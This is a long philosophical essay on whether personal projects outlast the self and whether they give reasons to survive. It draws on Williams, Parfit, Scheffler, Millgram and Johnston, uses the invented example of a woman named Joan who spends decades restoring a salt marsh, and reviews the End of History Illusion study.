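In one large set of studies, people reported having changed a good deal in the past but expected to change little in the future. If people routinely revised their memories to match the present, they should have reported very little past change.

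### Expecting to stay the same

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited most of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% of these were women. Some people described themselves now and ten years earlier, while others described themselves now and as they expected to be in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30.

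| What people answered questions about | Number of people | Gap between expected and reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | 0.14 |
| Importance of ten values, such as success and security | 2,717 | 0.46 |
| Favourite music, holiday, food and hobby, and best friend | 7,130 | 0.19 |

The gap is standardised and would be 0 if expectations and reports matched. In every case, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. The gap for values narrowed with age but was still 0.34 among the oldest participants. Values are the closest of the three to what Williams meant by a project.

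In a smaller experiment, 170 people answered one of two hypothetical questions. Some said how much they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, and their average was $129. Others said how much they would pay to see a concert that week by the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier, and their average was $80.

The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. The French participants scored 0.51 for the change they reported and 0.65 for the change they predicted. So people seemed to judge their past change about right but underestimate their future change. However, passing moods and careless answers make people look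 more changeable than they are when they answer on two occasions, as the Americans did, whereas the French participants gave both answers in one sitting. The surveys also used different questionnaires, so the close match between 0.51 and 0.52 may be partly luck.

Jarrett (2013) objected in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the effect would be more convincing if it rested on data about actual change instead of memories. The American survey partly meets this objection for personality, but there was no such check for values, where the gap was largest.

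Berreby reported a different problem, raised by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of changing each of five favourites in the next ten years. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she says "the same" five times. But on average one and a half of them will change, and there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Her answers make her look as if she expects no change, though she has made no mistake.

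The study's supplement suggests that this matters. People had answered the questions about favourites on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. When the researchers analysed the answers in that form, the gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.06. But Ellenberg's objection doesn't explain why the gap was still there when 1,163 people simply rated how much they had changed as a person in the last ten years, or would change in the next ten.

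The illusion is probably real but smaller than the headline figures. It concerns the future, so it doesn't show that Joan is wrong about the last 40 years, but it suggests that at 30 she overestimated how much of her plan she would still care about at 40. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two causes. People like to think that they have already become who they ought to be, and they find it hard to imagine changing and take that as a sign that they won't. A project may seem to stretch far ahead partly because we fail to imagine how it will change.

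### Living without a story

In the same essay, Strawson mainly argues against two popular claims: that people naturally experience their lives as a story, and that they have to do so to live well or to be fully persons. He quotes the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who holds that people create their identity only by forming an autobiographical narrative. Strawson thinks both claims are false, and that those who make them are generalising from their own case.

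He says he has no sense of his life as a story and cares about how he is now, not what he has made of his life. His best historical example is Michel de Montaigne, the French essayist, who complained of a grotesquely bad memory and considered himself better at friendship than at anything else. Friends who judged his affection by his memory misjudged him. Another example is the Earl of Shaftesbury, who was willing to "lose self every hour, and be twenty successive selfs" so long as he kept his general outlook. Shaftesbury gives up the lasting self but keeps something like character in Williams's sense, which is close to the view that projects outlast selves.

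Hyvärinen, in *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, says Strawson's essay may be the most influential critique of narrative theories of the self, and easily identifies with people who don't feel that they were there in the past. Lukić (2024) concludes that Strawson limits the narrative theory without offering a valid alternative. Strawson's evidence is thin, but a few people who live well without seeing their lives as a story are enough to refute a claim about everybody.

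If Strawson is right, people can have long projects without telling a story about them. He points out that making coffee requires people to think ahead and do things in the right order, and he thinks it trivial to call that a narrative. Restoring a marsh takes longer, but it could go on in the same way. Each spring Joan checks what the winter has done and does what needs doing next. Her 40 years of work would still be one project if she lost the story she told about them, although she might have little to say when a journalist asked her about it.

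### Ideals that expire

The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that a long project is a good thing to have. In *Segmented Agency* (2013) he argues against the view that people are, and should be, unified over a whole life, and takes Bratman's theory as the best version of that view. Bratman thinks that long-standing policies express what a person really wants because they help to bind the person's life together. Millgram replies that a policy could do this without expressing what the person wants, just as a cover holds a book together without expressing what is in it.

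His larger objection starts from how human beings adapt. Most species adapt to one way of life, but people can specialise far more narrowly, in a profession for instance, and can later leave it and specialise in something else. Plans and policies work well within a stable way of life, where people can foresee most of what will happen, but work badly when that way of life collapses, because people can't plan for what they can't anticipate.

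Millgram's example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. His policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of his career decisions. They have served him well for years. Now his supervisor tells him that things will get better, and the rumours are about what happens to Jews the police arrest. If the professor sticks to his policies, he will probably die. To escape, he must give up even his ideas about what counts as a good reason to change his mind. Millgram thinks that he would then be thinking for himself in the fullest sense, and that a theory on which people are themselves only when they follow their policies can't explain why.

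Less dramatic cases are common. People often outlive their ideals, as many twentieth-century communists did. Suppose the sea begins to rise faster than silt can build up, so that Joan's marsh will be under water by the time she is 80. It would be foolish for her to go on as before. Millgram thinks that boredom and frustration are often signals to move on, and that for someone starting again, less continuity with the past is often better. He compares people to caterpillars, which become butterflies and are still the same animals.

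He allows that a life without such upheavals may be better, since people have many abilities that they are lucky never to need. He also admits that he cannot fully explain how people can tell when to move on. This is a serious gap, because boredom is a poor guide on its own. Joan has been bored every February for 40 years, and if she had taken it as a signal to move on, there would be no marsh. The professor's break with his past is also less complete than it looks. He gives up his policies about work, but he presumably leaves Germany because he wants his family to live, and he wanted that all along.

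### John Stuart Mill as a warning

In a book about the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill, Millgram (2019) argues that making a whole life into a single project undermines its coherence and that people should avoid an "overunified life". Mill's father and Jeremy Bentham brought him up to serve utilitarianism, then a radical programme for making everyone happier. He adopted the cause in his teens and lost faith in it during a mental crisis but, according to Millgram, couldn't give it up. With no motive of his own left, he relied on the authority of his father and Bentham, and later of his wife and stepdaughter, and exaggerated their abilities to convince himself that he was right to follow them. In a short essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, *who is a meaning of life for*, Millgram says that Mill believed he had the very best reasons for serving the cause but ended up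 feeling trapped by it.

McCabe (2020), in a review of *John Stuart Mill and the Meaning of Life*, finds little of this convincing. Mill's letters and diaries show that he was grateful for his life and content with what he had achieved, despite personal tragedies. He also walked, played the piano, studied plants and kept a cat and canaries, none of which served utilitarianism. One of Millgram's signs that Mill denied himself pleasure is that he ate the same inedible breakfast for most of his life, but that breakfast was a boiled egg, bread and butter, and tea.

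McCabe objects more generally that others chose Mill's project for him, and that Millgram conflates a life that has projects with a life that is a project. A person can reasonably want to avoid Mill's upbringing and still want to restore a marsh. Even if Millgram is right about Mill, the case doesn't suggest that lasting projects are an illusion, because if Mill was trapped for decades, whatever trapped him must have lasted.

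In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, Kauppinen agrees with the philosopher Amy Berg that the best lives don't revolve around a single project, but he thinks it is good for a person's projects to support one another. A soldier might become a better teacher because of what he learned in the army. Joan might run the village school's board well because she learned to deal with committees through her work on the marsh. She could then leave the marsh without feeling that she had nothing else to live for.

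### What a story can't change

Kauppinen also replies to the suspicion that people invent the continuity of their projects when they look back. "He was a soldier, and then he became a teacher" lists two events. "He became a teacher because of what he had experienced as a soldier" adds a causal claim, which may be false. Kauppinen grants that people sometimes forge connections where there were none, but thinks that some connections are real. The marsh is where it is because Joan breached the wall at 30. If a storm had instead broken the wall a mile away and created a better marsh there, Joan could tell a convincing story in which her work had led up to it, but the story would be false.

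Projects also leave evidence outside the person's head. Joan's notebooks show that at 30 she wrote about redshanks and hardly mentioned floods. Her helpers remember arguing with her about the grant. A post in the mud shows how much silt has settled, and an undrained marsh down the coast shows what a healthy one looks like. This evidence can be used to correct Joan's memory, as the tapes corrected Dean's, and to judge whether the work is going well without asking her.

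This reply has limits. Notebooks record what Joan wrote, which may not be all that she wanted. Her helpers' aims can change along with hers, and all of them can end up sure that the project was always about the floods. People also have witnesses to their characters, such as a sister who remembers how they used to lose their temper. So public evidence can show that a project really continued, but it doesn't show that projects continue better than selves.

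People can be right or wrong about many things they made up, so a sceptic can't show that a project is a fiction just by pointing out that people decide what counts as one project. People decided where France's border runs, but a hiker can still be mistaken about which side of it she is on. In *A Life Hack with a Future*, Millgram says something similar about selves. He thinks of a self as a virtual device that people overlay on a human animal to help them reason. People can accuse Joan of inconsistency if she promises to protect the marsh and then sells its topsoil, but not if a neighbour sells it. The device marks out whose commitments have to fit together, even though people made it up.

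The same applies to how Joan interprets her past. Millgram's magazine essay mentions a man in his seventies who regrets none of the mistakes of his youth, because without them his daughter would not exist. He reinterprets old events, but the mistakes and the daughter are both real. Millgram contrasts this with a kind of interpretation he finds in Friedrich Nietzsche, in which people idealise their own lives as lovers idealise each other and stop caring whether the picture is accurate.

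### Three tests

It should then be possible to tell a project that has really continued from one that only seems to have. Three tests seem useful:

- **Similar content.** The later aim resembles the earlier one, at the level of detail that guided what the person did.
- **Dependence.** The person has the later aim because of the earlier commitment, and would probably not have it otherwise.
- **Endorsed reasons.** Where the aim has changed, the person changed it for reasons that she accepted, and did not merely drift. Korsgaard's authorial connections are links of this kind.

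The table applies them to some things that have happened to Joan and some that might have:

| Change | Similar content | Dependence | Endorsed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stops digging creeks because the tide cuts better ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She stops talking about birds and starts talking about floods after a storm reaches the village | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| She comes to care about carbon figures because she has to report them every year | Partly | Yes | No |
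| She sells to a developer so that young people can afford to stay | No | Yes | Yes |
| She loses all memory of the marsh, moves away and happens to start restoring another | Yes | No | No change to explain |

The creeks are an easy case, because Joan changed only the means. The move from birds to floods is harder, but she still wants the tide to come in and the ground to rise, and she knows what the marsh can do about floods only because she has spent decades watching it. Her project seems to have continued and changed, roughly as a friendship does.

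The carbon grant is the most realistic threat. If Joan took the money to pay for fences and went on caring about the marsh, her aim never changed. But she has to submit reports every year, and a person can end up caring about the number in the report without deciding to. By 50 she might be placing the fences to impress the funder. The first two tests would hardly detect this change, and only the question about her reasons would reveal it.

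That question has to be about what moved her at the time. If her approval at 70 were enough, nearly everyone would pass, since people who drift tend to approve of where they end up. Notebooks help answer the question. It also helps to ask whether Joan at 30 could have understood the reason, even if she wouldn't have agreed with it. She would have understood a flood as a reason, for example. Millgram's professor shows why these tests can't be rules for how to live, since he is right to act on reasons that his earlier policies excluded. By these tests, the career he had planned ends, and he ought to want it to end.

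Joan's self-image gets mixed results on the same tests. At 30 she thought of herself as a birdwatcher and at 70 as someone who saw the floods coming, a change about as large as the one in her aims. But she never decided to become more patient after her divorce, or to tire more easily. People often choose and revise their projects for reasons, whereas many of their traits simply change. So a project may last no longer than a self-image, when we describe both in equal detail, and still be more of the person's own making.

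The tests don't depend on who holds the aim. The neighbour's daughter wants the tide to come in and the ground to rise. She wants this because Joan spent years showing her the creeks, and if she changes the plan, she will do so for reasons she accepts. By all three tests, she is continuing Joan's project.

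## If a project can go on without you, does it give you a reason to survive?

Joan may find it comforting that the neighbour's daughter can carry on with the marsh, but this is awkward for anyone who thinks people should want to survive for the sake of their projects. If Joan had trained nobody and kept the plans in her head, the work would collapse when she died, and she would have a strong reason to go on living. By teaching the young people from the village, she seems to have weakened that reason.

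The difficulty is clearest for people who give themselves up to a cause. Williams points out in *Problems of the Self* that people who want to lose themselves completely in a movement can consistently hope only that the movement goes on. A communist who has stopped caring about himself would have no objection to the party shooting him if it then prospered. Most people with a cause also want something from it for themselves, and how much reason the cause gives them to live depends on what they want from it.

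### Wants that leave out the person who has them

Another essay in the same book, "Egoism and Altruism", gives a way to work this out. Williams rewrites every want in the form "I want that p", where p describes what has to happen to satisfy the want. "I want lunch" becomes "I want that I have lunch". If p has to mention the person who has the want, Williams calls it an I-desire. If it doesn't, as in "I want that Mary be looked after", he calls it a non-I desire. Everyone's wants are their own, but an egoist ultimately wants only things for himself.

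The wording of a desire can mislead. An egoist might want Smith to pay some money into the bank, which sounds like a non-I desire, but he wants this only because he will get the money himself. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, describes a similar case in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977). A gambler bets $50,000 that a sick man will recover, then pays for the best doctors and nurses. He works as hard for the patient as a lover or a saint would, but he would presumably stop paying if someone called off the bet.

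A project can also depend on the person who has it. If a man wants to help someone only so that the person gets help, he is content when somebody else helps first. If he loses all interest once he can't do the helping himself, his desire was about himself. Williams admits that it is often hard to tell which kind of desire someone has.

Williams defends the existence of non-I desires against people who think that anyone who wants something to happen really wants to know, or at least believe, that it has happened. He uses a choice that we can adapt to Joan. A manipulator offers her two futures. In one, the marsh recovers, but she will soon be convinced that it has failed. In the other, the marsh fails, but she will be convinced that it has recovered. If Joan wants the marsh to recover, no philosophical argument should persuade her to choose the second.

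Non-I desires also don't have to be noble. Someone might want a sideboard kept polished, or want an enemy to suffer whether or not they ever hear about it. Williams imagines a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral after his death, just because it would be a striking event.

All these desires can be satisfied in a world that doesn't contain the person who has them. Williams asks us to compare two worlds in which the man who cares about Mary doesn't exist. In one, someone looks after her, and in the other, nobody does. The man prefers the first.

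This complicates the idea of a categorical desire. A non-I desire doesn't mention Joan, so it can't depend on the assumption that she will be alive, and is therefore always categorical. But it gives her a reason to stay alive only as a means to fulfilling it, just as she has a reason to keep the digger in good repair.

### Three things a project can need

Feinberg thinks other people might achieve some of our aims after we die, especially those that concern the public or other people's welfare. But he thinks most of our aims require that we do something ourselves, as when someone wants to write a novel, or that we benefit from the result, as when someone builds a dream house to live in.

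A project can therefore need an outcome, its holder's own part in it, or a relationship with a particular person:

| What the project needs | Joan's version | What happens to it if she dies tonight | How much reason it gives her to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome, whoever brings it about | The marsh recovers | It may still succeed | As much as the marsh needs her help |
| That she does it, or is there for it | She restores the marsh, or walks on it when it is whole | It stops where it is | A good deal, however capable the others are |
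| A relationship with a particular person | She goes on being a friend to the man she promised to be with when he dies | It ends | A good deal, and he has reason to want her alive too |

To illustrate the first row with invented numbers, suppose the marsh has a 90% chance of recovering if Joan lives another ten years. If she died tonight with no successors, the chance would be 40%, so her survival adds 50 percentage points. With a good trust in place, the chance after her death might be 85%, and her survival would add five points. If she has become stubborn and overrules people who know more than she does, her survival might even lower the chance. She would then have a reason to retire, but not to die, since retiring would help the marsh just as much.

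So Joan does give up some of her reason to live by training her successors, but only the part that comes from wanting the outcome. Similarly, a mother of small children may be desperate not to die because nobody else could look after them as well. When they have grown up, she no longer has that fear, but she still wants to see them, and she doesn't think she has lost anything by raising children who can manage without her.

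Joan's wish to restore the marsh herself, in the second row, need not be vanity, even if the marsh will recover without her. An amateur pianist has a reason to play even though better recordings exist, because she wants to play. Joan may likewise want to spend her mornings working in the mud, and a trust can't do that for her.

Still, wanting to have done one's share is different from wanting to keep doing the work. By 70, Joan has done her share. If that was what she wanted, she already has it, and dying won't change that. If she wants to keep doing the work, she has a reason to live until next spring, when she will probably have another.

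Relationships are the hardest projects to hand over. Part of what Joan wants is for her friend not to be alone when he dies, and a kind nurse could make sure of that. But the nurse can't take over a 40-year friendship, and if Joan's friend made a new friend after her death, that would be a different friendship.

Joan could find out what she wants by imagining that a charity offers to finish the marsh in 100 years instead of 150, on condition that she never sets foot on it again. If she would be simply delighted, she wants the outcome, and if she would refuse, she wants to do the work more than she wants the marsh. I suspect many people in her position would accept and be miserable, which suggests they want both.

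### Can a project succeed for someone who has died?

If the trust finishes the marsh 80 years after Joan's death, is that good for Joan or only for the marsh? If it is good for her, she loses less by dying than she might think.

Parfit takes up this kind of question in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* about what makes a person's life go best. One simple theory is that a life goes better whenever any of the person's desires are fulfilled. In Parfit's counterexample, he meets a stranger thought to have a fatal disease and strongly wants him to be cured. Years later, after Parfit has forgotten him, the stranger recovers. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better.

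The Success Theory avoids this result by counting only a person's desires about their own life. Parfit imagines that he is an exile who can never learn what has happened to his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is terrible, but on the Success Theory it doesn't make Parfit's life go worse. If their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up, so that one is unemployable and another becomes a petty thief, his life has gone worse, even though he never finds out. This is because he wanted very much to be a successful parent and failed. Parfit then asks why it should matter if the children's lives go wrong only after he is dead, since the exile would never have found out even if he had lived.

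This means that what happens to the marsh matters for Joan to the extent that it shows whether her own efforts succeeded. If the creeks silt up in 2100 because she dug them in the wrong place, part of her life's work has failed, but if a change in ocean currents drowns the whole coast, it is less clear that she has failed. If she only ever wanted the marsh to recover, no matter who did the work, its recovery isn't an event in her life, any more than the stranger's cure is in Parfit's. So people who care only that a cause succeeds, and not about their own part in it, would gain least from its success after their deaths.

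People disagree about whether anything can be good or bad for the dead, and Heathwood (2025) sets out the main argument on each side in *Posthumous Harm*. The argument in favour starts with harms a living person never feels. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but are always polite to his face. Many people think this is bad for him even if he never suffers. If something can be bad for someone without affecting their experience, it seems arbitrary to rule out events after their death just because they can't experience them. Hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain are good or bad for us in themselves, will reject the first step and say the man has not been harmed.

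The objection is that the betrayed man exists, unlike the dead. *The interests of the dead* describes Ernest Partridge's argument that an interest needs someone to have it, and that after death there is no such person. Feinberg at first answered that some of a person's interests survive, as the debts and claims of an estate do. But an estate has living executors and heirs, and it isn't clear who has the dead woman's interest in her marsh.

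Feinberg and the American philosopher George Pitcher later gave a better answer, that the person who benefits or suffers is the person as they were when alive. This doesn't require later events to change the past. In Pitcher's example, if the world blew up during the next American president's term, it would already be true that the current one was the second-to-last president. Later events would make that description of him true without anything happening to him. In the same way, if the trust succeeds, it was true of Joan at 30 that she was starting something that would succeed.

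Heathwood lists three other replies. Some philosophers look for something that still exists after death to take the missing person's place. Others accept that a person can be harmed at a time when they don't exist. Still others accept that the harm is real but happens at no particular time.

Pitcher's answer seems most plausible to me if it is about Joan's life as a whole. It would be odd to say that she was better off on a particular day in 1995 because of silt that settled in 2120, but it makes sense to say that she spent her life on something that worked. Someone who doubts even this can still think that the trust ought to keep to her plan, for instance because it promised her that it would. Heathwood notes that promises and rights might explain our duties to the dead even if we can't benefit them.

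But success after her death can't give Joan everything she wanted. It can make it true that her work was worth doing, but she won't be on the marsh to see the redshanks come back, and her friend will still have to die without her.

### What if nobody came after?

So far, Joan's death has seemed to threaten her projects. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that other people's deaths threaten many projects more. In *The Afterlife*, the lectures that became his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He doesn't believe that we ourselves live on after death.

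Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after we die. Few people would be indifferent to this just because they would already be dead, and Scheffler thinks they would lose interest in much of what they now do. Cancer research is an example, because a cure may be far off and would be valuable mainly for helping many people over a long time. Yet researchers do this work today, knowing that they may well die before anyone finds a cure.

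Joan's marsh has both of these features, and she has never much minded that she won't live to see it finished. But if she learned about the asteroid, she would probably wonder why she was still fencing out cattle.

Part of the horror of the asteroid is that it kills everyone we love. To remove that part, Scheffler borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but no one will come after the people now living. In the novel, most people sink into apathy, losing their appetite even for sex, and the hero finds little pleasure in books, music or wine. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he thinks that in such a world people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

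Scheffler concludes that in some ways it matters more to us that strangers who don't yet exist come into existence than that we and the people we love survive. He points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and nobody treats this as an emergency, but we would regard it as a catastrophe if no new people were born.

The two cases would affect the marsh differently. The asteroid would destroy it, but it would do rather well if people died out for lack of babies, since nobody would drain it again. Joan might then carry on if she still cared mainly about redshanks, but if she cared about floods, there would soon be no village to protect. Roman Altshuler makes a similar point in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, suggesting that protecting the African rhino might become more urgent in an infertile world, because the project would then have a clear end in sight.

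Scheffler considers two selfish explanations of why people would be upset by the end of humanity. One is that they would be upset only because their expectations had changed. He doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be any more confident in what they did. The other is that the youngest would have nobody to look after them in old age. He imagines robots doing that job, and cannot believe that people would then view the end of humanity as calmly as they now view their own deaths.

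Altshuler's main objection, that Scheffler compares two very different things, is harder to answer. We have always known that we will die, and we usually expect it to be a long way off, while the news about the asteroid or the infertility is sudden. A fair comparison would be with people who had always been immortal and learned in middle age that they were going to die. The news would surely wreck their plans, which might have included recording the death of every star. Knowing that we will die doesn't wreck our own plans because we made them with that in mind. On this view, people who have about 80 years take up work that they can pass on. Joan would not have needed to find successors if she had expected to live to 180.

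I think Altshuler is right that the comparison can't show that we care more about future people than about ourselves, because we chose our projects to suit the fact that we die and other people come after us. But given the projects we have, Joan's death would not make restoring the marsh pointless, while the end of everybody else probably would.

Altshuler reports that Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, who commented on the lectures, both doubted that the conjecture applies so widely. Frankfurt thought that painting a marvellous picture could be enormously satisfying even if nobody would be around to admire it for long. Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt with a quill and a scroll on a desert island that will sink soon after his death, and doubts that he would bother to write his reply to Scheffler there. But the island removes living readers as well as future ones, so the example is better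 evidence that we need other people while we are alive than that we need people to live after us.

Mark Johnston, who objected to Parfit's premise about what can matter, reviewed Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review. He thought it understandable that the prospect of human extinction would demoralise people, apart from any feelings about their own deaths. But he asked whether life would then be a kind of Ponzi scheme. If each generation's activities get their value from the next, and the human race will end one day, then the last generation's activities have no value, so neither do those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours. This would be a serious problem if all value worked like that, but the marsh needs people for only another century or so.

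Scheffler makes exceptions. Even in an infertile world, people would want to be free of severe pain, and he thinks they would still care a good deal about their friends. So friendship seems to be the opposite of the marsh restoration, which could continue after Joan's death but would become pointless if the human race then died out. Her friendship would end when she died, but the years she and her friend had together would lose little of their value if humanity ended later.

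He also doesn't think descendants are a full substitute for staying alive. When people and traditions we care about outlast us, the future seems less alien, "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Still, he writes, "Only survival could give us all of what we want", and he compares us to Moses looking at a promised land he will not enter.

### Do good people live on in others?

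Altshuler suggests that we care about the people who come after us because they give us a measure of personal survival. Johnston, in *Surviving Death* (2010), argues that for a good person this is literally true. He doesn't believe in souls, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No inner self lasts in such a way that it settles, whatever we think or feel, who will be us in the future.
2. What counts as a person's surviving depends partly on whose future that person is deeply disposed to care about as their own. If a people had always travelled by scanner and copier, and looked forward to each arrival as theirs, they would be right about themselves.
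3. Really good people give everyone else's interests the same weight as their own. Johnston uses the Christian word *agape* for this kind of love.
4. So good people are disposed to care about everyone's future as they care about their own.
5. They therefore live on in the people who come after them, while thoroughly selfish people simply die.

If Johnston is right, the difficulty at the start of this section disappears for anyone good enough. Joan would not have to choose between the marsh's survival and her own, because she would survive in the people restoring it. Johnston has to allow that one person can exist in many bodies at once, which most people will find hard to accept. But the argument is weaker where it moves from caring about someone as much as oneself to being that person.

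Suppose that Joan loves her neighbour's daughter as much as she loves herself, and that the daughter will have an operation without anaesthetic in 20 years. Joan would do as much to prevent it as if the operation were her own. But she doesn't expect to feel the pain, and loving the girl more would not change that. The two selfish patients awaiting a brain transplant wanted to know who would be in pain, and how much someone cares doesn't seem to be the kind of fact that could settle that.

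Johnston can reply that this begs the question, since he has already denied that there is a deeper fact about whose pain it will be. He could add that people's expectations about pain are part of the pattern of concern that determines who they are. But then *agape* isn't enough, because it is a way of caring about others that doesn't involve expecting to feel their pain, as when a saint sits up all night with a sick stranger.

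Williams's account of desires raises the same problem for Johnston. A man who wants Mary to be looked after acts on the thought "Mary needs help", which includes neither him nor his desire. The better the person, the more of their desires will be like this. So the people Johnston thinks are most certain to survive are those whose concern for others is least about themselves. They may not mind dying very much, but that would be because they no longer seek survival, not because they will survive.

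## Would projects make an endless life worth wanting?

Unlike a saint who no longer seeks survival, Joan has a use for extra years. She wants to keep working on the marsh and to walk on it when it is whole, which means living to 180. By then she would probably have started something else, perhaps another marsh down the coast, and would want time for that too. Anyone with projects therefore seems to have a reason to live for ever. Williams agreed that projects give people reasons to go on living, but thought no human character could supply enough of them for an endless life.

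### Elina Makropulos at 342

Williams made his argument in "The Makropulos Case", an essay in *Problems of the Self* named after a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In the play, a sixteenth-century court physician tries out an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina. When the action begins, she is 342 and has been 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula over the protests of some older men.

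Williams first argues against Epicurus and Lucretius, who held that death can't be bad for people because they won't be there to suffer it. He replies that as long as Joan has categorical desires, death is bad for her because it would stop her getting what she wants, so it is better for her to die later than now.

Why doesn't this add up to a reason to live for ever? Williams set two conditions that an endless life would have to meet before Joan could reasonably hope for it:

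- It must clearly be Joan who lives for ever.
- The life ahead must be suitably related to the aims she now has in wanting to survive at all.

He thought that a lasting body was enough to meet the identity condition. The condition about aims is harder to meet, because Joan's character must either stay the same or change. If it stays the same, only a limited number of things that make sense to a woman like her can happen, and eventually they will all have happened, as they had for Elina. If it changes enough to keep her interested, the woman who enjoys those later centuries will want things that mean nothing to Joan today, so Joan has no reason to look forward to that woman's life.

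Williams saw Elina's boredom as more than a low mood, calling it "a reaction almost perceptual in character" to how little the world still offers a person. A drug that cheered her up would only stop her noticing that nothing was left for her. He thought almost anyone who took the elixir would eventually be bored in the same way, whatever their character.

Williams rejected the idea that an endless life would be worth wanting if it were a series of quite different lives in the same body, with new desires each time. Someone who hopes for this must want her future desires to arise and be satisfied, whatever they turn out to be. Williams objected that she should at least be able to see how a person with her character could come to have them. He thought that someone who had lived through everything, like the prophet Tiresias in Greek myth, would end up with no character at all.

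The other is to find an activity so absorbing that boredom becomes unthinkable, such as the eternal contemplation some philosophers have hoped for. Williams saw no reason to think that anything could absorb a person with a definite character at every moment for ever. And if a man did lose himself in such an activity, it would be doubtful whether he was the one living for ever.

### How fast could projects change?

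People's projects change in ordinary lives too, and few people conclude from this that they should die at 50. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a very long life might be different. Suppose that Joan always has 20 projects and replaces four of them every ten years. In one version, every project is equally likely to be replaced. In the other, she keeps two for good, say the marsh and a friendship, and replaces four of the other 18 each decade.

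| Years from now | Original projects left, if any of them can go | Original projects left, if two are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 2.0 |

If any project can be dropped, about half of them remain after 30 years, 11% after 100 and 0.1% after 300. By then, the chance that any of the original 20 is left is about one in 40. Yet Joan never has a sudden break, because in every decade she still has 16 of the 20 projects she had in the decade before. In Parfit's terms, her projects are continuous throughout, but the woman of 330 has almost no direct connection with the woman of 30.

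If two projects are permanent, the woman of 330 is still doing something Joan cares about. Nearly everything else in her life is new, which gives her enough variety to keep her from being bored. Williams's choice between a fixed character and a changing one leaves out this mixture, which resembles many ordinary lives.

Over 30 years the two versions give almost the same result, 10.2 and 10.5. Joan could reach old age with no way of knowing whether a few of her projects would last for centuries or all of them were slowly disappearing. The Berkeley study followed people's goals for little more than 20 years, so we can't learn from it which is more common.

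### Is an unbroken chain enough?

Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, report the philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell's answer that projects overlap "like the threads in a rope", which holds together even though no thread runs its whole length. Chappell therefore thinks Joan at 30 has reason to care about Joan at 1,000, because that future and those projects will be hers.

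Schechtman thinks that people can lose the identity that matters to them slowly as well as quickly. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, adds that a slow loss may be worse. Parfit's young Russian, who fears that age will make him greedy, might prefer a sudden transformation to years of watching his convictions wear away. If he lived for two thousand years, he would probably end up caring even less about the peasants than the old man he dreads becoming.

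Altshuler suggests that people disagree about this partly because they look in different directions. The Russian may look back in old age and find his youthful ideals foolish, but he has no doubt that they were his. As the philosopher Peter Goldie pointed out, he couldn't be ashamed of them otherwise. When he looks ahead at the age of 25, he sees the same change as the destruction of what he cares about most. Altshuler thinks we should use the forward view to decide whether immortality is desirable, because someone who waits to look back will always have to wait longer. On his reading of Williams, Joan's later projects must therefore connect with her present ones in a way that she can foresee.

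Taken strictly, this requirement is too demanding. Pereira and Timmerman describe an objection from David Benatar, who points out that small children lack nearly all the categorical desires they will have as adults. As a child, one of the two co-authors wanted to be a professional footballer and would have found the prospect of becoming a philosopher alienating, but that child surely had a reason to grow up. Altshuler could answer that people know roughly what a human life of 80 years contains, even if they can't predict their own. Nobody has a similar idea of what someone might be doing after 3,000 years.

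A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan supports Williams better. A 20-year-old has an illness that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about 60 more years, which she can expect to be happy, but it would transform her personality. She would hate the sports she now likes, love the music she now despises, lose touch with her closest friends and make plans that seem bizarre to her now. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. But the treatment works at once, so it breaks the chain that Chappell relies on.

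Williams's own view seems to lie between requiring a direct link and accepting any chain. Gorman's *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* quotes a passage from "Persons, Character and Morality" in which Williams says that great psychological changes can put a person's future beyond his present interest, but that he might regain an interest in it if someone filled in the series of changes leading there.

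Tanyi and Karlander (2013), in *Immortal Curiosity*, make this more exact with Williams's later theory of reasons. On that theory, a person has a reason only if it connects with what she already cares about, directly or through sound deliberation. Saul, who persecuted Christians, had no reason to look forward to life as Paul the Apostle, because he became Paul through a sudden conversion on the road to Damascus rather than through deliberation. But if Joan came to want houses on the marsh because young people kept leaving the village, she could follow each step from her present concerns, even if she disliked where they led.

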